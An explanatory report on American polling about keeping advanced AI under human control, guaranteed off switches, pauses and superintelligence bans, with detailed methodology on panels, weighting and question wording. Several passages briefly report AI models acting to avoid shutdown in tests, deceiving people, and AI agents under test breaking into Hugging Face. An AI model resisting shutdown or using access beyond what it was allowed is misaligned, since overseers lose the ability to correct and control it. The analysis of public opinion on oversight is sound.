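# Public opinion on human control, shutdown and pausing of advanced AI, and on AI replacing politicians

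## How polls about AI are taken and how to read them

Polling on the control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took off in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then pollsters, most of them in the United States, have asked whether people want AI to stay under human control, meaning that people can direct, correct and stop a system and make the final decisions. They have also asked about an off switch (a guaranteed way to shut a system down), a slowdown (development at a lower speed) and a pause (a halt to work on more powerful AI for a set time or until developers meet a stated condition). Some have asked about a ban, which has no end date, on superintelligence, also called superhuman AI, which is AI smarter than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Large majorities usually take the cautious side. Other surveys ask whether AI should make decisions,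 or hold seats, that now belong to elected politicians, and some respondents, usually a minority, like the idea.

Few people know much about AI when they answer these questions. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 U.S. adults by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, found that only 24 percent answered 12 or more questions correctly about what AI can already do, and just under half knew whether it can deceive people. People who form an opinion while reading a question rely on the information in it. The results therefore depend a good deal on who answered, how the pollster found them and exactly what they read.

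### Who answers

A probability panel starts with a random draw from the population. AmeriSpeak, run by the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, is one example. The AP-NORC Center, which NORC runs with the Associated Press, uses it for its polls. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for a July 2026 poll, NORC draws households at random from a list covering about 97 percent of U.S. households, so that each has a known chance of selection, then tries to recruit them by mail, email, telephone and visits. The weighted recruitment rate was 24.9 percent, and 29.7 percent of the members invited to the July poll finished it, for an overall response rate of 7.4 percent. If the other 93 percent differ from respondents in how they feel about AI, and not only in age or schooling, NORC cannot fully correct for it.

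With an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up and the pollster picks a sample from those who did. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters drawn from such panels through a supplier called Cint Exchange. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used several panels, including Ipsos iSay, Dynata and Disqo, for its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. YouGov, which polls for CBS News, has its own panel. The method is fast (AIPI finished its interviews in two days), but nobody knows what chance a given American had of being in the sample. A pollster can make the sample match the country on age, race and past vote, but it will still consist of people who fill in online surveys, and they may well be more at ease with AI than other Americans.

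AIPI answers this worry with a check it ran in 2023, when it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check could not reveal a bias that both panels share.

Some polls are harder to classify. Bryson Gillette reached its 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel, and wrote that "all respondents were randomly selected." Selecting people at random from a volunteer panel still produces a sample of volunteers, and the firm's methodology note doesn't identify the panel or the source of the phone numbers. Fox News (2026) used a different kind of sample for a January poll. Its pollsters drew 1,005 registered voters at random from a national voter file, then called them or texted them a link.

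Polls also differ in the people they cover. Some cover all adults aged 18 and over, some only people registered to vote, and some only likely voters, those the pollster expects to turn out. Likely voters tend to be older, and AIPI found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41 percent of those under 35. A poll of likely voters should therefore show somewhat more worry about AI than a poll of all adults, even if both use the same question.

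### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one, until the sample's mix of ages, races, education levels and other traits matches the population's. AIPI weighted on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which are questions planted to catch those who click without reading.

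Weighting can greatly change the makeup of a sample. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the published list of questions and totals, 823 of the 1,007 respondents (82 percent) got the follow-up question for people who had voted in 2024, but in the weighted results 95 percent had voted. The weighting must have reduced the other 184 respondents to 5 percent of the total, so that on average each of them counted as about a quarter of a person and each voter as about 1.16 people.

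Uneven weights reduce precision because fewer people account for more of the result. The effective sample size is usually approximated as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Weighting AIPI's 1,007 interviews only for the split between voters and non-voters gives an effective sample size of about 900.

The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for chance in who landed in the sample. Pollsters normally state it at 95 percent confidence: if they drew the sample again and again, about 95 draws in 100 would land within that distance of the figure for everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, with opinion evenly divided, the formula is

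margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

For 1,007 people, the formula gives a margin of error of ±3.1 points, but AIPI reports ±4.2. Solving the formula for *n* with a margin of 0.042 gives 0.9604 / 0.001764, or about 544, so AIPI's weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 544 people. The ratio of the two sample sizes, here about 1.85, is the design effect.

Most pollsters leave readers to work out the design effect, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports it as 1.67 for a sample of 1,320 adults. The simple formula gives a margin of error of ±2.7 percentage points for that sample. Multiplying this by the square root of 1.67 gives ±3.49, close to the center's own figure of ±3.48.

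AIPI's loss of precision from weighting is fairly large but not extreme. In the same week of June 2026, Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) had 1,012 likely voters and a margin of ±3.7, the same precision as about 700 simple random interviews. The loss can also vary between polls by the same firm. YouGov's May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), had a margin of ±2.7, while its September poll of 2,051 adults, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), had a margin of ±2.5. Probability panels lose precision to weighting too. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, summarized in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), had 2,140 adults and a margin of ±2.9, the same precision as roughly 1,100 simple random interviews.

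The 2025 survey that Bryson Gillette ran and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published has 2,000 respondents and a margin of error of ±2.2 points. That is the result of the simple formula, which makes no allowance for weighting, although the firm did weight the sample. If weighting widened the margin by the same proportion as in AIPI's poll, the true margin would be about ±3.0. AP-NORC's ±2.9 is the more realistic figure, even though it looks worse than ±2.2, and AP-NORC had more respondents and a randomly recruited panel.

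The margin of error narrows as opinion becomes lopsided. For the 86 percent who told AIPI they want an off switch, it is about ±2.9 points instead of ±4.2. The margin is wider for subgroups. In its July poll, AP-NORC put it at 5.4 points for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. The margin for a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so Democrats and Republicans in that poll had to differ by about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

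These margin-of-error calculations don't account for a skewed panel or a leading question. They also assume a random sample, which opt-in polls don't use.

### What respondents read

An agree/disagree question presents one statement and asks whether the respondent accepts it. AIPI used this format to ask about shutdown, with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Respondents could agree, disagree or say they were not sure, and they read no argument against it. Another item joined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure somebody deals with it. Respondents who accepted only one claim had no way to say so.

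The known weakness of this format is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Pollsters can catch its crudest form. NORC, for example, deletes interviews from people who rush through the questions or give the same answer all the way down every grid, but such checks miss people who agree out of politeness and answer at normal speed.

Nobody has directly measured how large the acquiescence effect is for AI, but Anthis and colleagues come closest. In their 2023 sample, 71.3 percent agreed with the statement "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development," while 48.9 percent chose "It's too fast" when they could also choose fine, too slow or not sure. Some of this 22-point gap comes from the 18.6 percent who were not sure about the pace; among people with a view, 60 percent said too fast. The remaining 11 points or so may be acquiescence, or they may be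 people who find today's pace acceptable but would still support slowing it. The data cannot separate the two. A second test in the same sample suggests a smaller effect. When the researchers rewrote a question about a six-month pause, replacing its supporters' arguments with those of its critics, support fell by only about 3 points, from 69.1 to 65.9 percent.

A forced choice makes the respondent pick between two stated positions. This removes the tendency to say yes, but the result depends on which alternative is offered. AIPI asked about building data centers nearby in two ways, with identical wording for the ban. 57 percent chose the ban when the alternative was data centers operating with no rules specific to AI, but only 38 percent did when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to safety and security requirements. Each figure measures support for the ban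 only relative to that alternative, so a pollster who wants a larger share can offer a less appealing one.

AIPI used a middle form for several items, in which respondents read what supporters and critics say about one proposal and then support or oppose it. Across eight AIPI questions on federal oversight, some of this type and some forced choices, between 59 and 78 percent of respondents favored oversight. The wording changed the size of the majority by up to 19 points but never reversed it.

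What respondents read before a question can also affect their answers. Anthis and colleagues showed respondents short definitions, worded as plainly as they could. Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll gave a much fuller description of superhuman AI, including the view of many researchers that it could follow expert-level AI "potentially within months or even weeks." The description mentioned benefits as well as risks, but the general public has not read it, so the results show what people think after reading it.

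### Six polls and their sponsors

Six American polls come up repeatedly in the debate. The most recent is Bryson Gillette's survey of registered voters, which Mousicos (2026) reported for the technology site Tech.co in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

| Poll | Field dates | Sample | Panel | Margin | Who paid for or published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS 2023 supplement, Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | opt-in | ±3 | Sentience Institute |
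| FLI/Bryson Gillette, Bryson Gillette | Sept. 29–Oct. 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults | text message and an unnamed online panel | ±2.2 | Future of Life Institute |
| AIPI, AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | opt-in | ±4.2 | AI Policy Institute |
| CBS/YouGov, CBS News | Sept. 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 adults | opt-in | ±2.5 | CBS News |
| AP-NORC, Labow | Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | probability | ±2.9 | Associated Press and NORC |
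| Bryson Gillette, Mousicos | end of Sept. 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | — | ±3.1 by the simple formula | Bryson Gillette |

Two of these sponsors campaign on AI. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter for a pause. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) presents itself as a research and polling group, but its *New Polling* (2026) includes its January figures beside a statement from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who said the results were "why we need AI legislation now." The Sentience Institute studies how people regard AI systems that might have feelings. Its researchers recommend safety-focused policy, but they preregistered each AIMS wave, meaning they put their plans on record beforehand. Bryson Gillette sells public affairs and communications work. CBS and the Associated Press aren't promoting a bill, though they do have an interest in striking headlines.

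A poll's figures are not wrong just because its sponsor has a cause. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is close to what AIPI gets with its own statements on control. A sponsor's cause is more likely to influence which results it emphasizes. AIPI calls its forced choices the central questions of its survey, but the cover of its report features the 86 percent support for an off switch, which comes from an agree/disagree item with no opposing statement.

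### Events that polls followed

Polls taken at different dates are also hard to compare. AIPI conducted its poll a month before the worst AI security incident of 2026, and the three September polls were taken after it. When a June figure and a September figure differ, the cause may be the news, the panel or the wording, and readers cannot tell which from the published totals. Annenberg's design helps because 1,241 of its 1,320 respondents had also answered its previous survey in February and March, so the two surveys mostly compare the same people. But Annenberg also finished interviewing before most of the year's news about AI, on July 19.

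- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter, signed by leading academics and executives, for a six-month pause on advanced AI development.
- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI is testing break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI set out in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).
- Early September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.
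- The following week: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from the AI company Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives."
- September 12, 2026: Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agree, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported.

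## Keeping AI under human control

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), which was then part of the University of Oxford. Eighty-two percent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. That statement is hard to disagree with, and respondents had to decide for themselves who should do the managing and what could go wrong.

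Later questions are narrower, but four different things still go by the name of human control:

- control over powerful systems: people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, however capable it is
- human decisions about people: a person, and not software, decides who gets a job, a loan or parole
- a right to deal with a human: anyone whom an AI system serves or judges can ask for a person instead
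- deciding without AI: people keep the ability to make up their own minds without its help

A society could have one of these without the others. A bank that uses a simple program to reject loan applications has complete control over the program, because the bank can rewrite it or switch it off at any time. But the applicants don't get a human decision and may have nobody to complain to.

### Control over powerful systems

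In September 2026 AP-NORC asked adults how important each of six goals should be in the U.S. government's approach to AI. The Associated Press's story on the poll, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), gives approximate results, and Labow adds detail on the parties.

| Goal | Adults who call it extremely or very important | Parties |
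|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | about 8 in 10 | similar |
| Protecting U.S. workers | about 8 in 10 | similar |
| Minimizing environmental harm | most | Democrats higher |
| Growing the U.S. economy | most | Republicans higher |
| Promoting technological innovation | about half | similar |
| Competing with countries such as China | slightly fewer than for innovation | Republicans higher |

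Human control is level with protecting workers at the top, and some respondents probably had both in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, then brought up the killer robots in *The Terminator*. AP-NORC's item covers AI in general, so "control" could refer to either the trucks or the robots.

Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all six very important. Many must have rated several highly. If 80 percent of adults rated human control highly and 80 percent rated protecting workers highly, at least 60 percent rated both highly (80 + 80 − 100). The same calculation gives an overlap of at least 30 percent between human control and innovation, and at least about a quarter between human control and competing with China.

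People who want both human control of AI and an edge over China matter most for policy, because President Trump argues against slowing AI down by saying China would gain an advantage. They make up between a quarter and nearly half of all adults. AP-NORC's ratings don't show which goal they would give up if the government could not achieve both. To find out, a survey would have to ask respondents to choose between the two directly or divide 100 points among the six goals.

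Even the order of the ratings is a poor guide to what people would choose. Innovation rated slightly higher than competing with China in AP-NORC's list. But when the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters in June 2026 to choose between two similar goals, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. The two polls are not an exact match, because "enemies" is a stronger word than "China" and some people who like innovation may not care for developers.

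AIPI asked about losing control of AI without mentioning a competing goal. Respondents read that as AI becomes more powerful "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed." Of the respondents, 84 percent agreed, 7 percent disagreed and 10 percent were not sure. Agreement was 87 percent among Democrats and 82 percent among both Republicans and independents.

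Agreement was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 77 percent, according to the AI Policy Institute. Some of the poll's age groups have only about 200 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about ±9 points after the poll's usual loss of precision from weighting. Younger voters may therefore be no different from other voters on this question.

Besides joining two claims in one item, AIPI did not define "addressed", which could mean more research, a licensing system or a ban. A voter who wants only research and a voter who wants a ban would both agree. The order of the questions may also have raised agreement. Shortly before this item, respondents had answered questions about government testing and review of AI, two of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. They had also read objections, such as red tape and slower innovation, but none to the idea that control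 is at risk.

Three other AIPI questions give some idea of what happens when control has a price or an opponent:

- 78 percent preferred mandatory safeguards, including safeguards against AI "evading human control", to no regulation of AI systems, which got 8 percent. The same option also promised to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons, so the result can't be credited to control alone.
- 69 percent wanted the government to focus on reviewing advanced models for serious risks before release, and 19 percent wanted it to help American companies develop AI quickly. The question mentioned the argument about staying ahead of foreign competitors. The risks it listed were attacks and threats to infrastructure, and loss of control was not among them.
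- 55 percent supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 26 percent opposed it. Supporters' arguments included the loss of human control, while opponents warned that China would carry on without restrictions.

These are different policies, so the fall from 84 to 55 percent doesn't reliably measure how much support the counterarguments remove. Some opponents of international agreements would support action by Congress at home. From these numbers, I think a majority supports keeping control of AI, but a good deal less than 84 percent would support a specific policy with specific drawbacks.

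### What people expect

In Bryson Gillette's poll of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, 61 percent thought that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligence if companies built it, as Mousicos reported. The firm's definition of superintelligence mentioned scientific research, strategy and persuasion. A system would need strategy and persuasion to get around the people overseeing it, so the definition may have made some respondents more pessimistic.

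If registered voters are similar to other adults on this point, at least four in ten Americans think both that keeping AI under human control is highly important and that superintelligence would escape that control (80 + 61 − 100 = 41). Some of them presumably conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, and 58 percent of the registered voters polled oppose building it. Others may want the government to find a way to control it. Some seem resigned, like Theusch, who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI and that "it's going to evolve." Neither poll shows how many people hold each of these views.

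Pessimism about control also predates ChatGPT. According to AI Impacts, a research project that keeps a list of surveys on AI, 51 percent of respondents to a 2021 survey thought it likely that "humans won't be able to control AI," and 67 percent were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable. Many people worry about things they don't consider likely, so a pollster who asks about concern will get a larger number than one who asks about likelihood.

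The 51 percent from 2021 and the 61 percent from 2026 do not establish a trend, because they come from different questions. The 2021 survey asked about AI in general, and the 2026 survey asked about a hypothetical system that outperforms humans at nearly everything. A respondent could be optimistic about the first and pessimistic about the second without having changed their mind.

Several other polls measure fear of harm, which is related to loss of control but not the same. CBS News found in September 2026 that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity, but its question specified that developers build it without proper safeguards, so respondents who expect good safeguards could still give that answer.

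Far fewer people, 33 percent, saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI in an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. The share was 40 percent among Democrats, 34 percent among independents and 24 percent among Republicans. The question wasn't specifically about superintelligence, so the result isn't directly comparable with Bryson Gillette's, but the 28-point gap suggests that many people imagine losing control of AI without it killing everyone.

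### Human decisions about people

The best evidence on who the public thinks should make decisions about people comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey series led by Rutgers University researchers. They surveyed 5,154 adults through PureSpectrum, an opt-in supplier, between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* summarizes the results for five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure.

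For each decision the survey asked about, including hiring and parole, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final call without human supervision. Between 45 and 54 percent, depending on the decision, said AI should not be used at all. The share who would let AI assist but not make the final call was 34 percent for hiring and 26 percent for parole.

Between 79 and 88 percent of respondents want to keep AI from making the final decision in hiring, either rejecting it or accepting it only as an assistant. A similar share told AP-NORC that human control is highly important, although the questions have little in common. For parole, the total is between 71 and 80 percent. At least one in ten respondents must have given some other answer on parole, such as being undecided.

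Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, said that people "seem to draw the line" at unsupervised decisions that significantly affect human lives. That describes the people who accept AI as an assistant, but the largest group is stricter. Someone who says AI should not be used in parole decisions at all would also object to a judge who reads an AI system's risk score and then decides for herself.

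Organizations that use AI often promise that "a human makes the final decision," but this can describe very different practices. An official who reviews 300 automated recommendations a day and approves nearly all of them is still formally making the final decision. Rutgers' answer options separate AI that assists from AI that decides, but they don't specify how carefully the human must review the AI's work.

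By the time of the survey, 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, and 27 percent used one every day. Using AI daily doesn't seem to remove the unease, since 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all respondents. Daily users also knew little more about AI. When respondents judged 12 statements about it as accurate or inaccurate, the average score was 48 percent correct overall and 49 percent among daily users, about what guessing would produce. People's views on AI in parole hearings are therefore more likely to come from a sense of who ought to judge people than from knowing how often the software is wrong.

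Party loyalty doesn't explain the results well. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of people confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Yet in August, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI.

The answer options pollsters offer also affect how large the "humans only" group looks. Ipsos (2026) asked in July whether respondents would trust humans, AI, humans using AI, or none of these to do various jobs. For creating news reports, 55 percent trusted humans, down from 59 percent a year earlier. If both samples had about 1,000 people, chance could easily produce a change of that size. Offering "humans using AI" as a separate choice is a good idea, because otherwise people who would be happy with a journalist who uses AI for research have to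 choose between humans and AI.

### A right to deal with a human

A right to deal with a human is weaker than a rule that humans must decide, because an organization could use AI for every routine case and still respect the right, as long as anyone who asked could get a person. The right should therefore appeal both to people who want no AI at all and to people who don't mind it until something goes wrong.

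The right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that an AI system is involved, and most people want to be told. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, 76 percent said companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and 77 percent said schools should disclose when AI evaluates students. Fewer than 6 percent disagreed with any of these.

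A right to deal with a human costs money to provide, and would probably mean longer waits or higher prices for the public. Even strong support for having a human available would be weak evidence of how many people would wait 40 minutes on the phone for one when a chatbot could answer immediately. A survey could test this by adding a waiting time or a fee to the human option and measuring how quickly support falls as the wait or fee increases.

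### Deciding without AI

People can also lose control by coming to depend on AI, even if it does what they tell it to. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 62 percent of adults in the poll for ABC News and the Washington Post see a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. More adults see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent), about as many see a high risk to many jobs (65 percent), and far fewer see a high risk of extinction (33 percent).

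Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from its KnowledgePanel, a probability panel, from October 9 to 13, 2026, with a margin of error of ±2 points, or ±2.8 for several questions asked of only half the sample (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH's reprint of the ABC story). The sample is better than Rutgers' or AIPI's for estimating what all adults think, but respondents only rated the risk, so the result doesn't show whether they want anyone to do something about it.

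Most of the policies people support for controlling powerful AI systems would not prevent dependence on AI. An off switch or a government safety test would not help a student who can no longer write an essay without a chatbot. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico whom the Associated Press interviewed for its own poll, worried that AI "can make people lazy" because they no longer have to research things for themselves. She also said that the speed of AI development didn't bother her. A poll with questions only about runaway machines or the pace of development would not have recorded her concern about dependence.

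Majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (63 percent) and Republicans (55 percent) share the worry. It is more common among adults under 50, at 67 percent. If about half of adults are under 50, the figure for older adults would be around 57 percent.

This age pattern is the reverse of AIPI's, where older voters were much more concerned about AI than younger ones. The ABC poll also found that 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI's effect on society bad, against 53 percent of those 40 and over. The Los Angeles Times reported that AP-NORC's data showed more concern among people under 30 than among people 60 or older. Unlike AIPI, AP-NORC and Ipsos recruit at random and interview all adults. Young people who sign up for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, or young people who vote may differ from those who don't. The questions differ too. Whatever the cause,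 it isn't safe to assume that a poll of likely voters overstates the public's worry about AI.

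## Being able to shut AI down

In the June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 86 percent of likely voters agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," while 6 percent disagreed and 9 percent were not sure. This was the most lopsided result of any policy question in the poll. The detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) give the results by group, in percent.

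| Group | Interviews | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,005 | 86 | 6 | 9 |
| Democrats | 361 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| Republicans | 339 | 83 | 9 | 9 |
| Independents | 304 | 86 | 3 | 10 |
| Aged 18–34 | 214 | 74 | 13 | 13 |
| Aged 35–49 | 281 | 83 | 5 | 11 |
| Aged 50–64 | 204 | 87 | 5 | 8 |
| Aged 65 and over | 306 | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| Did not vote in 2024, or other | 244 | 76 | 12 | 12 |

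The five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could be chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points. The 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest voters is too large to be chance, with a margin of about 9 points, but it may be specific to this kind of sample. In AP-NORC's poll, young adults were more worried about AI than older ones, so the 74 percent could understate young adults' support for an off switch.

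People who didn't vote in 2024 were also less likely to agree. They are a small share of a poll of likely voters but would be a larger share of a poll of all adults. If they made up a third of the sample, about 83 percent of respondents would agree and about 8 percent would disagree. This is a rough estimate, because the non-voters in AIPI's sample are people it expects to vote next time, and they may differ from people who never vote.

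### How much the wording could add

Respondents saw the off-switch item last of three consecutive agree/disagree statements, all favoring caution and none presented with a counterargument. The first was that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI.

Acquiescence would raise the 86 percent, because anyone who says yes out of habit, haste or politeness is counted as supporting a guaranteed off switch. AIPI could have canceled this out by showing half the sample the reverse statement, that companies may run the most powerful systems without one. Acquiescence would then have raised measured support for the off switch in one half and lowered it in the other.

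It may have added about 11 points to support for the statement about slowing AI in the survey by Anthis and colleagues. If it added as much here, support for an off switch would be about 75 percent. Subtracting that survey's whole 22-point gap would still leave 64 percent.

Some opponents will have agreed out of habit, so true opposition is higher than the 6 percent who disagreed, but it can only be much higher if most opponents did this. If half of them did, true opposition would be 12 percent. For it to reach 50 percent, 88 percent of opponents would have had to agree with a short, plainly worded statement they opposed. Even if everyone who was unsure was an opponent, and half of all opponents had agreed out of habit, opposition would be 30 percent.

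This calculation covers only people who already had an objection when they answered, so it can't include those who would turn against an off switch after hearing its possible downsides.

### Shutdown questions in a second poll

One other poll comes closer to testing that. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, and asked them three questions that mention stopping or shutting down AI. The percentages below are from its *AI Principles* (2026), which lists the questions and results.

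| What respondents read | Format | In favor | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI must have mechanisms that let human operators shut it down promptly | agree/disagree | 83 | 3 | 14 |
| Nobody may design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | agree/disagree | 76 | 6 | 18 |
| AI must stay under human control, with a "dependable off-switch", or AI should have more independence because speed and scale matter | forced choice | 77 | 11 | 12 |

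In the first question, 69 percent strongly agreed and only 14 percent somewhat agreed. People who say yes just to be agreeable would probably choose the milder option more often. A smaller share, 66 percent, agreed with another principle in the same format, that decisions about AI's role in society should require democratic support. Someone who agrees with any statement would have agreed with both, so the 17-point difference between 83 and 66 percent must come from what the two statements say.

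The forced-choice question gave respondents the argument that mandatory oversight and strict control rules "slow progress and block useful systems," and that safety should come from good engineering, monitoring and quick fixes. With that argument included, support was 6 points lower than on the simple shutdown statement, and opposition was 11 percent instead of 3. If opposition to AIPI's off switch grew by the same 8 points, it would be 14 percent. If it grew in the same proportion, it would be about 22 percent, though that ratio is unreliable because the 3 percent is a small, rounded number.

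The comparison has two weaknesses. The cautious statement in the forced choice also included promises that people would decide what to delegate to AI and that its builders would be honest, so some respondents may have picked it for those reasons. The opposing statement did not rule out an off switch, so the 11 percent may include voters who want AI to run with less supervision but still want a way to stop it.

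The list of four forbidden designs in the second question has a similar problem. Forbidding these designs got less support than the shutdown mechanism, possibly because some people would like AI to improve itself so it can find new medicines faster, even if they don't want it to resist shutdown.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), the survey tested the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI has endorsed, so FLI had a stake in the answers. The margin of error of ±4.7 points is what a simple random sample of only about 435 people would give, so the sample is also less precise than it looks. However, FLI gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which included questions about made-up politicians and policies, and this should reduce the influence of people who will agree with anything.

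The evidence on shutdown therefore comes from four questions by two organizations that campaign on AI. FLI and AIPI describe their methods in almost identical words, so any bias in online panels of likely voters probably affects both polls. Both took place before the Hugging Face break-in in July. None of the four questions was about giving a government the power to order a shutdown, or mentioned what would happen to businesses or hospitals that depend on the system.

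### What the question leaves open

AIPI didn't tell respondents who would be able to shut the AI down. FLI's shutdown question specified "human operators", which in practice probably means staff of the company that runs the system. People might prefer someone else. When AIPI asked who should set safety standards for the most advanced models, 62 percent chose the government and 24 percent chose the companies. When Bryson Gillette asked in 2025 who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

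An off switch controlled by the federal government could divide the parties more than the 86 percent suggests. Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to want an off switch, but in an AI Policy Institute poll, 56 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans favored having the federal government test AI models before release. One explanation is that Democrats don't trust the Trump administration to do the testing. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. Democrats who want an off switch might not want the president to control it.

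The question also didn't specify what would justify shutting a system down. A company could do so after the system has caused harm, after it fails a safety test, or as soon as it does something its operators can't explain. Acting early would mean more false alarms that interrupt people's work, but waiting might make the shutdown too late to help. Respondents who wanted a switch for emergencies gave the same answer as those who would use it right away. The second group is probably small, since CBS News found in September that very few Americans think AI should be stopped completely.

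The method is open too. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges in its report that the item named no mechanism, and it describes three layers at which people could control an AI system:

- access to chips: licenses for the specialized hardware that trains and runs advanced AI, and attestation, a way for a chip to prove to an outside party that it is authorized
- limits on the deployed model: the company cuts off customers' access, disables some abilities or makes smaller corrections that stop short of a full shutdown
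- power and network: someone cuts the electricity or the network connection, or physically enters the data center

These methods differ widely in what they would stop and whom they would affect. Refusing a license for new chips doesn't stop a model already running on old ones, unless the old chips can also be disabled remotely. A company can limit a model on its own computers, but not a copy that somebody has stolen or downloaded. Cutting the power stops every program in the building, including those unrelated to AI, and leaves copies running elsewhere. A respondent who pictured a company suspending a chatbot was agreeing to much less disruption than one who pictured a data center losing power.

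The word "guaranteed" may matter most. According to the AI Policy Institute, researchers considered reliable shutdown an unsolved problem even before today's systems existed. If nobody can yet guarantee shutdown, some respondents may want companies to build the best switch they can, while others may think the most powerful systems shouldn't run until a guarantee exists. The second position is close to a ban, and the question doesn't distinguish it from the first.

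### What people know about AI resisting shutdown

In tests, some advanced AI models have acted to avoid being shut down. The AI Policy Institute gives this as a reason for asking the question, but most respondents probably didn't have it in mind. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, fewer than half of adults knew that AI can act to prevent its own shutdown, while more knew that it can deceive people.

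Bryson Gillette asked respondents whether AI could already do each thing, would be able to within a few years or later, or never would. That result therefore counts someone who thought AI would start resisting shutdown in two or three years as wrong, although that person is not complacent. The survey also predates the security incidents of 2026, so more people may know the correct answer now.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do." Acquiescence could inflate that figure too. But if AIPI's voters resemble the people in that survey, at least a quarter of them hold this view and also want a guaranteed off switch (86 + 41.5 − 100 = 27.5). They may see the switch as an ordinary safety feature, like the one on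 a table saw, or as protection against the people giving the AI orders. They may also assume that building one is easy.

The public's limited knowledge could affect the choice among AIPI's three layers. Operators can stop an obedient model at any layer. If a model resists, limits that depend on its own software are less reliable, and cutting the power makes more sense.

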